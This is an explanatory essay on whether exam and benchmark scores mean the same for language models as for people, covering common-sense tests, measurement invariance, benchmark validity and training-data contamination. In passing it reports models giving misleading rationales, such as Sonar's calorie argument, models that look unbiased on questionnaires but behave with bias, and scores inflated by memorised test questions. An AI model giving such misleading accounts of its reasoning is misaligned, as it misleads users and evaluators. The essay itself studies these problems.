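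SQUABU depends on being easy for people, so it needs evidence that it is, but Davis offered no results from people. Davis was confident about the basic questions but much less confident that high school students would do well on the harder set.

### Easy questions in text

The SQUABU questions are no longer a good test because they have been online for more than a decade and a model may have been trained on them. Other researchers have since written new tests on the same principle, such as SimpleBench, which has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some with misleading details. According to SimpleBench, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%, just below the human average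 of 83.7%.

That title is now out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro as of September 8, 2026. The human figure comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus five points, and differences between the nine people would widen it. It is therefore safer to say that the best models have matched people on this test than that they have surpassed them.

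Models can still fail a single easy question. One that spread online in early 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. You have to drive, since the car needs to be there. Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Only five models answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. The polling company Rapidata also asked 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. The other 28.5% surely knew that you can't wash a car that isn't there, but they probably saw "50 meters" and answered too quickly.

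Something similar seems to happen in models. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models that anyone can download, and six recommended walking to a car wash 100 meters away. It then varied the distance and, for comparison, asked the same question about a trip to a coffee shop. As the distance grew, the preference for walking faded along a curve of the same shape for both trips. The six models switched to driving to the car wash at distances ranging from 200 meters to 3 kilometers. Hiding the distance moved every model toward driving, but changing the purpose of the trip had only small and inconsistent effects. A model that correctly recommends driving to a car wash 5 kilometers away may therefore do so only because that is a long walk.

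Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests of this kind, in which numbers and details distract from something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling an electric car at a gas station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models scored below 30%. These figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the team kept the requests that a strong model had failed.

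Wu and colleagues followed up on cases in which a model had identified the problem but carried on anyway. When they asked about the relevant fact without the distracting task, the models often answered correctly. Davis had worried about programs that lacked common knowledge, but these models often have it and don't use it. A plain question like "Can you fold a watermelon?" wouldn't reveal that failure.

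In October 2025, students at a Swiss university looked for questions that seemed easy for people but that the leading chatbots got wrong. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned them into *Blind-Spots-Bench*, a benchmark of 235 questions. Nine months later, by July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were answering about 84% and 83% of the text questions correctly. Models did worse on questions with pictures, where the top score was 67%, and none got more than 60% on tasks such as counting objects in an image.

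### Pictures and video

Tests with images still show large gaps between people and models. *BabyVision* (January 2026) reported that the best model it tested, Gemini 3 Pro, was about 20% behind six-year-olds on basic visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., July 2026) found a far larger gap on tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly. Its 85 questions include following a rope through a tangle and counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Programs that let models write their own image-processing code scored between 25% and 51%.

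Newer models do better but are still well behind people. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 13, 2026) contains 2,876 questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra got 65.6% right, even though an answer counted if any of three attempts was correct. On counting questions it got 27.5%. The comparison favors people, however, because the team kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, which makes the human score 100% by design, and removed questions that models found easy.

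*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) may offer the fairest comparison of people and models. Its 522 questions are about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Reviewers chose questions whose answers people agreed on, which helps the human score, but the selection process described in the paper doesn't favor questions that models fail. Twenty people got 93.1% right, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Without the pictures and videos, the model got 6.6%, so it wasn't just guessing from the wording.

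These failures may not be the kind Davis had in mind. Davis wanted SQUABU to be hard because of the common sense it required, not because of the pictures. When Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, 53% came from misreading what was visible, such as a person's role or the direction something was facing. Another 41% came from failing to infer what wasn't visible, such as a motive or an earlier event, which is much closer to Davis's concern. Only 5% came from faulty logic.

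### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC-AGI puzzles, started by the AI researcher François Chollet, are meant to require only knowledge that every person has. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, lists what this includes: objects don't vanish, some quantities are larger than others, and shapes can be symmetrical or sit inside one another. In the original puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win.

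Models' scores rose from near zero to perfect in about half a year. The spring score below is from the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and the others are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

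A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the higher score is arguably the better one to compare with humans.

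ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports a human score of 100%, but this doesn't mean that an average person solves everything. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people solved one game in 2 of 12 attempts and another in 9 of 13. The 100% for people on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 is also misleading, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which puts the proper figure at about 53%. These puzzles may need only basic knowledge, but they are much harder than the question of where the peanuts are.

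A better comparison is how many moves a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

### Whether the questions stay hard, and what an exam can show

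Davis's forecast about machines has held up less well than the claim about exams. In 2014 Davis expected AI programs to remain "idiot savants" for the foreseeable future. A year later Davis wrote more cautiously that it would not be very surprising if programs could answer questions like the one about Harrison's horses in ten years. That estimate was about right, since leading models now match people on SimpleBench and beat the typical successful player at ARC-AGI-3.

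Images are the main exception, though the gap is narrowing there too. On the questions by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 30.0%, and GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 53.6%. A particular question that is easy for people may not stay hard for machines.

The claim that exams can't show whether a machine has basic knowledge doesn't depend on whether the machine has any. Two models that know the same physics would get nearly the same score on Davis's practice test even if only one of them also knew everything a ten-year-old knows, because hardly any of the questions test that knowledge. An evaluator would have to ask about the basics to tell the models apart.

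In 2026, GPT-5.2 scored higher than every human applicant on the University of Tokyo's science exam, yet it answered "walk" all ten times Wunderlich asked it about the car wash. Wunderlich used default settings, and the model may have done better with more time to reason. Still, no one could have known from its exam score to check for this error.

Models that score well on hard tests also tend to do better on easy ones, but so far the pattern is too loose for an exam score to be indirect evidence of common sense, as it is for people. Researchers can discover the pattern only by giving models both kinds of test. Wu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning avoided more of their traps. But when Santelmo and colleagues compared models that had similar scores on established benchmarks, the ones that companies keep private did about ten percentage points better on easy questions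 than the ones that anyone can download. Claude Fable 5 led most rankings for reasoning and coding when it scored 3.5% on the test by Zhang and colleagues.

Even a right answer to an easy question can mislead evaluators, because the model may not have found the intended rule. Mitchell's group gave three models and a group of people simple ARC-style puzzles and asked them to explain the rule they had used. For the puzzles they solved, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other explanations were wrong or missed the point of the puzzle.

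In a stranger case that Wunderlich found, Perplexity's model Sonar correctly recommended driving to the car wash. Its stated reason was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 meters. When asked ten more times, it made the same argument but told the user to walk.

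## Whether a score means the same for a person and a model

When a student and a language model both get a question right, they may have reached the answer in different ways. Sonar, for example, correctly recommended driving to the car wash, but its reason was to cut pollution. If this happens on many questions, equal scores can reflect quite different abilities. Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed, because they often wanted to give a test developed with one group to another, such as speakers of a different language. They check for measurement invariance, which means that test takers of equal ability have the same chance of getting each score, whatever their group.

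Sühr and colleagues argue against reading a model's exam score as a sign of a human ability without making this check. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which has no pulse even if the monitor displays a number.

### One equation for each question

The argument starts from a simple equation for a test taker's score on one item:

X = α + λξ + ε

- X is the score on the item.
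- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability that the examiner wants to measure. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists usually choose a scale on which the average person is at 0 and most people fall between −2 and 2.
- λ (lambda) is the item's loading, the number of marks by which the expected score rises when ability rises by one unit.
- α (alpha) is the expected score of someone whose ability is 0, so an easy item has a high α.
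- ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky guess or a careless slip. It averages out to zero.

A straight line is a poor fit for items that test takers get either right or wrong. For those items, the SAT's curves serve the same purpose as the line, with the difficulty b corresponding to α and the discrimination a to λ.

The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993:

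F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F gives the probabilities of the scores, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side describes the scores of people in group g with ability y, and the right side describes those of everyone with ability y. The test is invariant if the two sides are equal for every group and every level of ability, which means that once you know a person's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score.

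The groups don't have to be equally able. If one school teaches algebra better than another, its students should score higher on a fair algebra test. For this reason, *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on finding biased test questions, warns against judging fairness from total scores alone.

In the equation above, full invariance means that α, λ and the spread of ε are the same in both groups. Researchers sometimes settle for metric invariance, which requires only equal loadings (λ). An extra unit of ability then adds the same number of marks on average in both groups, but one group may still score higher on some items than equally able members of the other, so comparing a member of one group with a member of the other is still unsafe.

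### Two totals of 28

Suppose a physics test has four questions worth 10 marks each. Questions 1 and 2 are standard textbook problems, while questions 3 and 4 describe unfamiliar situations. People's marks on all four depend equally on how well they understand physics. But one language model has seen so many textbook problems that it gets full marks on questions 1 and 2 regardless of how well it understands physics. The table leaves out ε because it averages zero.

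| | Expected marks, people | A person with ξ = 1 | Expected marks, model | The model, with ξ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 5 + 2ξ | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Question 2 | 5 + 2ξ | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Question 3 | 5 + 2ξ | 7 | 4 + 2ξ | 4 |
| Question 4 | 5 + 2ξ | 7 | 4 + 2ξ | 4 |
| Total | 20 + 8ξ | 28 | 28 + 4ξ | 28 |

The person and the model both score 28 out of 40. An examiner who knows only how the test works for people will solve 20 + 8ξ = 28 and conclude that ξ = 1 for both. That is right for the person but wrong for the model, whose understanding is average. On another unfamiliar problem, we should expect 7 marks from the person and 4 from the model.

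The examiner will also underestimate the model's progress. If the developer raises the model's understanding from ξ = 0 to ξ = 1, its total goes from 28 to 32. Using the human scale, the examiner would read those four extra marks as half a unit of improvement, but the model has improved by a full unit.

Researchers can't observe a test taker's ξ directly, so they estimate the loadings from the answers of many test takers. Scores on items that depend strongly on the same ability tend to be correlated, and researchers use a method called factor analysis to estimate the loadings from these correlations. If the loadings for two groups differ by more than chance would explain, they reject invariance.

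This method requires test takers whose answers differ. When every leading model gets every question right, each item has zero variance, like the item 2 + 3 in the math quiz, and researchers cannot estimate its loading. Checking what an exam measures in models therefore gets harder as their scores approach full marks.

### Personality and attitude tests

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the check with the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality test in which people rate how far they agree with 60 statements on a five-point scale. One statement, that the person is inventive and finds clever ways to do things, should reflect open-mindedness and none of the other four traits in the test. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, and its loadings on the other traits were 0.22 or lower.

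The researchers then had GPT-4 take the test 100 times. The statement's loading on open-mindedness was only 0.25, about the same as its loading of 0.24 on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset. When the scores and traits are on a standard scale, the square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

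This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure comes from 470 different people, whereas GPT-4's comes from one model answering repeatedly. People differ from one another in lasting ways, but GPT-4's runs differed because it chooses words partly at random. If one person took the test 100 times, their answers might not follow the five traits either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so the researchers had to leave those out. They concede that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, but say they also failed to find invariance when they created variation in other ways, such as by telling a model to answer as an invented person.

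Two other studies reached similar results. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two personality questionnaires to three models and found that the questionnaires did not measure the same traits in the models as in people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the GPT-4 comparison, found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

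That habit can make a model's average look human. Suppose a model chooses 4, "agree a little", for both statements. Scoring reverses the answer about introversion, turning the 4 into a 2, so the model's average for extraversion is 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that a model that had simply agreed with everything had an ordinary human personality.

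The evidence is mixed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on four questionnaires and found that the items on work performance grouped together in models much as they do in people. But on average, 67% of the pairs of scales within a questionnaire were too closely related in models to count as separate traits, compared with 33% in people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes studies in which the human pattern reappeared when researchers analyzed what models wrote freely, or gave models detailed situations instead of abstract statements. The format of a test may therefore be part of the problem.

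For anyone who wants to use a test, it matters even more whether the scores predict what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined this with 17 models and standard tests of sexism, racism and morality. They paired each test with a task that people might really give a model:

| Test | Task | What the researchers looked for |
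|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for men and women | Stereotyped words that can affect hiring |
| Racism | Recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users | Better-off neighborhoods for white users |
| Morality | Give advice on realistic dilemmas | Advice that favors values such as fairness or respect for authority |

The test scores did not predict how the models behaved, even though the sexism and racism scores were positively correlated with each other (0.47), as theory and studies of people predict. Correlations between scores and behavior in the tasks were weak or negative for all three tests. They were negative for sexism and racism, so the models that looked least prejudiced on those tests tended to behave worse. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low score for sexism, but its letters for women were full of words about warmth and kindness.

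Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers the caution that developers train into models, while a request for a reference letter does not. The order of the answer options also mattered far more than it does for people. When the researchers reversed it, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. The researchers used only one task for each test, so a different task might have matched better. Still, a company that relied on the questionnaire could have chosen a more biased model because it looked less biased.

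### From personality to physics

These results provide little direct evidence about exams. A personality test asks people to describe themselves, but a model may have no stable self to describe, and because there are no correct answers, it can pick whatever sounds agreeable. A physics question has a correct answer, and a model that correctly answers hundreds of new physics questions can solve problems of that kind. Sühr and colleagues apply their conclusion to exams as well, but they give no loadings for an exam. Evaluators still need to check whether an exam score means the same for a person and a model, since the two can get similar totals for different reasons on either kind of test.

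Exam writers check individual questions for invariance with a method called differential item functioning, which *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces to 1979. The method usually uses a person's score on the test itself as a stand-in for ability.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied this check to students and chatbots, and believed they were the first to do so. They used a 22-question high school chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-question math section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times.

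For each question, the researchers fitted this equation:

logit P = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

P is the probability of a right answer, and logit P is the logarithm of P / (1 − P). R is the test taker's score on all the other questions, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If only R matters, β₂ and β₃ are zero and the question works the same way for both groups. A nonzero β₂ means that chatbots do better or worse than students with the same R, and a nonzero β₃ means that the size of this gap depends on R. The researchers flagged a question if these terms were statistically significant and improved the fit by a set amount.

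The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 math questions. The researchers replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times to see how many false alarms to expect. In those trials, the method never flagged a math question but repeatedly flagged three chemistry questions, all of which were poor at distinguishing strong students from weak ones. One of the three was among the ten chemistry questions flagged for chatbots.

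The chemistry results look much like the two totals of 28:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16: tracking concentration through several steps | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| 17: change of mass in an experiment with a metal | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| 6: interpreting a model of particles in a solution | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| 14: calculating a mass from the volume of a gas | 82.7% | 45.8% |
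| 15: comparing volumes of gases | 78.3% | 36.5% |
| Average of all 22 questions | 71.4% | 76.3% |

Two chemistry experts who looked at the flagged questions thought chatbots did well where a firm rule leads to the answer, even when a wrong option was a common misconception among students. Chatbots struggled with diagrams, long calculations and hints in the wording. In question 15, for example, students had to realize that gas volumes measured under the same conditions are proportional to the amounts of gas.

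This is the most direct evidence that exam questions can work differently for models and people, but it has several weaknesses. Twenty runs of one chatbot are not independent in the way 20 students are. The older and newer chatbots also performed very differently, so a figure near 50% may mean the newer ones were usually right and the older ones usually wrong. The newer chatbots may also have seen some of the questions in training. Neither test was a professional exam, so the study provides no evidence about law or medicine.

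A deeper limit is that the method can show only that a question behaves differently from the rest of the test. A model that had memorized every answer would get each question right, as its top score on the others would predict, so the method might flag nothing. A test can therefore pass this check even if it measures memory in the model and understanding in the students.

Some researchers have also compared which questions are hard for people and for models, often hoping that models could replace students in trials of new exam questions. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reported that ChatGPT got some questions on a physics test right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, a pattern very different from students'. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with students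 in reading, history and economics and found none reliable enough to stand in for students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models can partly reproduce the order of questions from easy to hard but get the actual difficulties wrong. On a national exam in Brazil with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty.

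When the order of difficulty differs between people and a model, a score of 70% may stand for a different set of right answers, so an evaluator can't assume that the model has the same knowledge as a student with 70%. The difference doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability being tested, though. Long division is harder than 2 + 3 for a person but not for a calculator, which gets both right.

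### Different names, similar rankings

The same doubts apply to benchmarks that AI researchers write themselves. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, models should rank similarly across them and somewhat differently on benchmarks for other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested these expectations by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, with up to 1,000 items from each. Seventeen of the benchmarks were for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and the other 39 were for safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests.

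The researchers excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the top models from the middle ones, and four on which answer format distorted the results. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Benchmarks for different capabilities, except summarization, often ranked the models alike. The rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark typically agreed about as well as those on two reasoning benchmarks.

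Desai and colleagues then checked this with the answers to single questions. They used item response theory, the family of methods behind the SAT's curves, to predict answers they had held back. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair, and the other gave it one for each. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using two abilities raised this probability by only 0.011 on average for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, so there was no sign that reasoning and knowledge needed separate abilities.

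The method can detect a large difference. Cautious models do well on benchmarks that test whether they refuse harmful requests, and badly on benchmarks that test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, separate abilities raised the probability by 0.062.

An individual benchmark's name can also be misleading. One passage in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must then answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings for accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

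Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or written answers marked by a language model, tended to rank models similarly. A shared format predicted this agreement better than a shared subject did.

Language models' scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rise and fall together, but this does not show that the two are the same thing in a model. People's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, even though vocabulary and arithmetic are different skills. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out a general ability that might raise scores on everything.

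Model size could produce a similar pattern. Among children aged 5 to 15, the better spellers are usually the faster runners, because both skills improve with age. Models in these studies vary enormously in size, and larger ones tend to do better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when researchers apply psychologists' factor analysis to benchmark scores, the main "ability" they find is often little more than a stand-in for size.

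Kearns proposed a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model fitted a large collection of public results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it removed the dominant factor that seemed to reflect size. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than a method that ignores measurement error. So it may be possible to tell capabilities apart after allowing for size, even where the raw rankings look alike.

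Sühr and colleagues also argue that a new benchmark's agreement with older ones can count against the claim that it measures "general intelligence". Its maker may cite as support that the models that do well on older intelligence benchmarks also do well on the new one. But if the older benchmarks really measured the amount of computing that went into training, the new one probably does too.

Work by Desai and colleagues and by Kearns shows that a benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures, even when only models are compared. They didn't compare models with people, so their work can't settle whether a benchmark measures the same ability in both.

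### Rankings without a human trait

Many uses of benchmarks don't require them to measure a human trait. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt made this case in 2025, as Sühr and colleagues recount. Hardt credits benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning, because they let researchers try any method that improves the score. The resulting rankings often hold up on other data and related tasks. The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 study that built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks in which programs label pictures. The programs' accuracy changed on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed much the same.

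The physics example shows why this can work. The model's score overstated its understanding relative to people's, both before and after that understanding improved. But its total score rose from 28 to 32, so anyone comparing the two versions would have picked the better one. Ranking models requires only that better models score higher, even if a score means something different for a model than for a student.

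Sühr and colleagues accept this defense of benchmarks, but only for models trained on the same data and tested on related tasks. Suppose another developer's model wasn't trained on textbook problems, so each of its answers depends on understanding, as a person's do. With ξ = 0.5, it would get 20 + 8 × 0.5 = 24 marks and rank below the model that scored 28 with ξ = 0. Similarly, because so many MMLU questions are about law, a developer could raise a model's average with extra training in law without making the model more intelligent in general. Companies rarely reveal all the data behind their models, so buyers usually can't tell whether two models were trained on the same data.

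A program that scores 90% on one set of questions may score lower on the next. But the researchers go too far when they also argue that accuracy figures are "essentially meaningless" because small random changes can shift them. If the programs kept the same ranking on the rebuilt picture tests, their scores can't have moved entirely at random.

Their condition about training data may also be too strict. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from 31 families, whose developers surely didn't all use the same data, yet the rankings agreed across many capability benchmarks. That supports Hardt, at least for telling strong models from weak ones. It helps less when a buyer is choosing between two models of similar strength, because differences in training can then matter more than the difference in ability. A test can also fail even as a ranking, since the questionnaires on sexism and racism tended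 to put models in the wrong order.

Hardt's defense doesn't apply to claims such as OpenAI's that GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam. That percentile compares the model with people, who learned law differently and from far less text. A model's rank among people on one task may not hold on another.

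## Exam questions that were in the training data

People who take the bar exam have usually practiced on past exams, but they haven't seen that day's questions. A language model may have read the questions and their answers during training. Researchers call this contamination, whether the model saw the exact questions or close copies. A contaminated score partly reflects memory, even if the examiners meant to measure legal reasoning or physics.

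### How the questions get there

Exam questions can enter a model's training data at either of two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers refine it with a smaller set of examples, such as problems with worked solutions. Exam boards post past papers, practice books end up online, students compare answers on forums, and other websites translate or reword this material.

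*GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) considers how Polish medical exam questions might have entered the training data. The official exam papers went online in April 2023, and one of the models in the study had training data up to December 2023. It probably didn't learn the answers from the official files, which were zipped and had the answer letters separate from the questions. But doctors who had taken the exams may have discussed them online before the official release. A model can learn an answer from such a discussion even if nobody quotes the question exactly.

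Exam material in training data can overlap with a test in several ways:

- **Exact copies** have the same wording as the test question.
- **Close variants** have different names, numbers or wording but the same solution. A model that has read how to find the speed of a car that covers 150 km in 2.5 hours has little left to work out when a cyclist covers 45 km in 3 hours.
- **Repeated questions** come from the exam writers themselves, as in the Regents science tests. Davis warned that if a developer trains a program on some years' papers and tests it on others, the score will probably be unrealistically high, even though no one has leaked anything.

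Students also practice on past papers, so some of this help is fair. But a student works through a few, while a model may have been trained on every paper ever posted online.

### What contamination does to a score

A simple model shows how much a leak can matter:

observed score = c·m + (1 − c)·a

Here c is the share of questions the model has seen, m is its accuracy on those, and a is its accuracy on new ones. Suppose it has seen 30% of an exam's questions, gets 95% of those right, and gets 60% of new questions right. Its score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.705, which overestimates its accuracy on new questions by 10.5 percentage points.

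The error is the observed score minus a, or c(m − a). A large leak therefore adds little to a model's score if the model would have answered the leaked questions correctly anyway. If a were 0.93 in this example, the error would be only 0.6 points. The same leak can raise a weak model's score much more than a strong one's.

The evaluator can't calculate a model's accuracy on new questions from its score without knowing c, the share of the exam's questions the model has seen. If m, its accuracy on those questions, is 0.95, a score of 0.705 could come from a model that has seen 10% of the questions and gets 68% of new ones right, or from one that has seen half and gets 46% of new ones right.

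The formula also relies on two unsafe assumptions: that the seen questions are as hard as the rest, and that training on them doesn't help the model answer new ones.

### OpenAI's check on GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company searched the model's pre-training data for exam questions. OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the questions and the data, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question. If any of these strings appeared in the data, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated each exam score without the contaminated questions and published the lower of the two scores.

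On the law school admission test (LSAT), 39 of the 100 questions had a match in the training data. GPT-4 answered 64.1% of the matched questions correctly and 83.6% of the others, although memorization should have produced the opposite pattern. Without the matched questions, its score rose from 163 to 169, which would have moved it from about the 88th percentile to the 97th.

Some of these matches may not have helped GPT-4 much. The search covered the question or its context, such as a reading passage, but not the answer. A passage can be online without any of the questions about it. Luck may also explain part of the gap, since 39 questions is a small sample.

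Alternatively, the matched questions may have been harder. In that case, the remaining 61 were an easier exam than the one people took, and the 97th percentile is too high. LSAT percentiles come from people who answered the whole test, so a fair comparison would need people's results on the same 61 questions. This problem arises whenever an evaluator removes questions from an exam, and it gets worse as more are removed. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, 45 of the 55 questions had a match. GPT-4 got 75.6% of those right and 60% of the other ten, but with only ten questions, each one changes the score by ten percentage points. Both essay tasks on the GRE had a match, so removing them left no essays to score.

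Across all the exams, removing the matching questions lowered scores about as often as it raised them, and the change was usually small. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. That follows only if the search found most of the contamination, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could miss copies with small differences in wording. OpenAI also didn't check the post-training data, which it thought unlikely to contain any particular question.

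Later work found that a search of this kind can miss most "semantic duplicates", meaning training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every task in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. OpenAI's 50-character method would have removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.27% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods they tried, combined, would have removed only 10.9% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

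Text matching works poorly for programming, because two programs can do the same job without sharing a line. It would probably catch more copies of a history question, but it could miss a physics problem with new numbers and a new story as easily as it misses a program.

### Before and after the cutoff

Evaluators can use dates instead of text matching to rule out memorization. A model can't have memorized a problem that appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021, and every Codeforces contest has an exact date, so evaluators can identify the problems that appeared later.

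In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite Horace He's finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. They then tested it on easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before September 5, but none from after September 12. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though it had no internet access.

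The samples are small, but gradual changes in difficulty can't explain such a sudden drop at the cutoff. The finding doesn't undermine the Codeforces rating that OpenAI published for GPT-4, which was below the 5th percentile, because OpenAI had used recent problems. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that memorization had helped GPT-4 on the other exams, but they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date.

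JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, did allow a comparison between older and newer questions. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 exam, which was too new to be in its training data, and 0.396 on questions from earlier exams. This difference of about 0.06 is far smaller than the drop on Codeforces, and some of it may reflect easier exams in earlier years. Contamination can therefore affect the same model's scores much more on one test than on another.

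Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that memorization is a matter of degree. Even if a model has never seen a question, its training data contains so many similar ones that it may need much less reasoning than a student does. Comparing the model's scores on older and newer exams can't detect this, because new exams usually resemble old ones.

### New versions of old questions

Researchers can also rewrite a question and see whether the model still gets it right. After a professor gave ChatGPT an A+ on a business school exam question, Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, wrote another question that tested the same concept. ChatGPT's answer to the new question was incoherent. A single question is weak evidence, and a reader commenting on the AI Snake Oil post reported that GPT-4 got Mitchell's version right every time.

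The larger experiments began with GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school math problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. To check that the two sets were alike, they asked people to spot the one new problem among five. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

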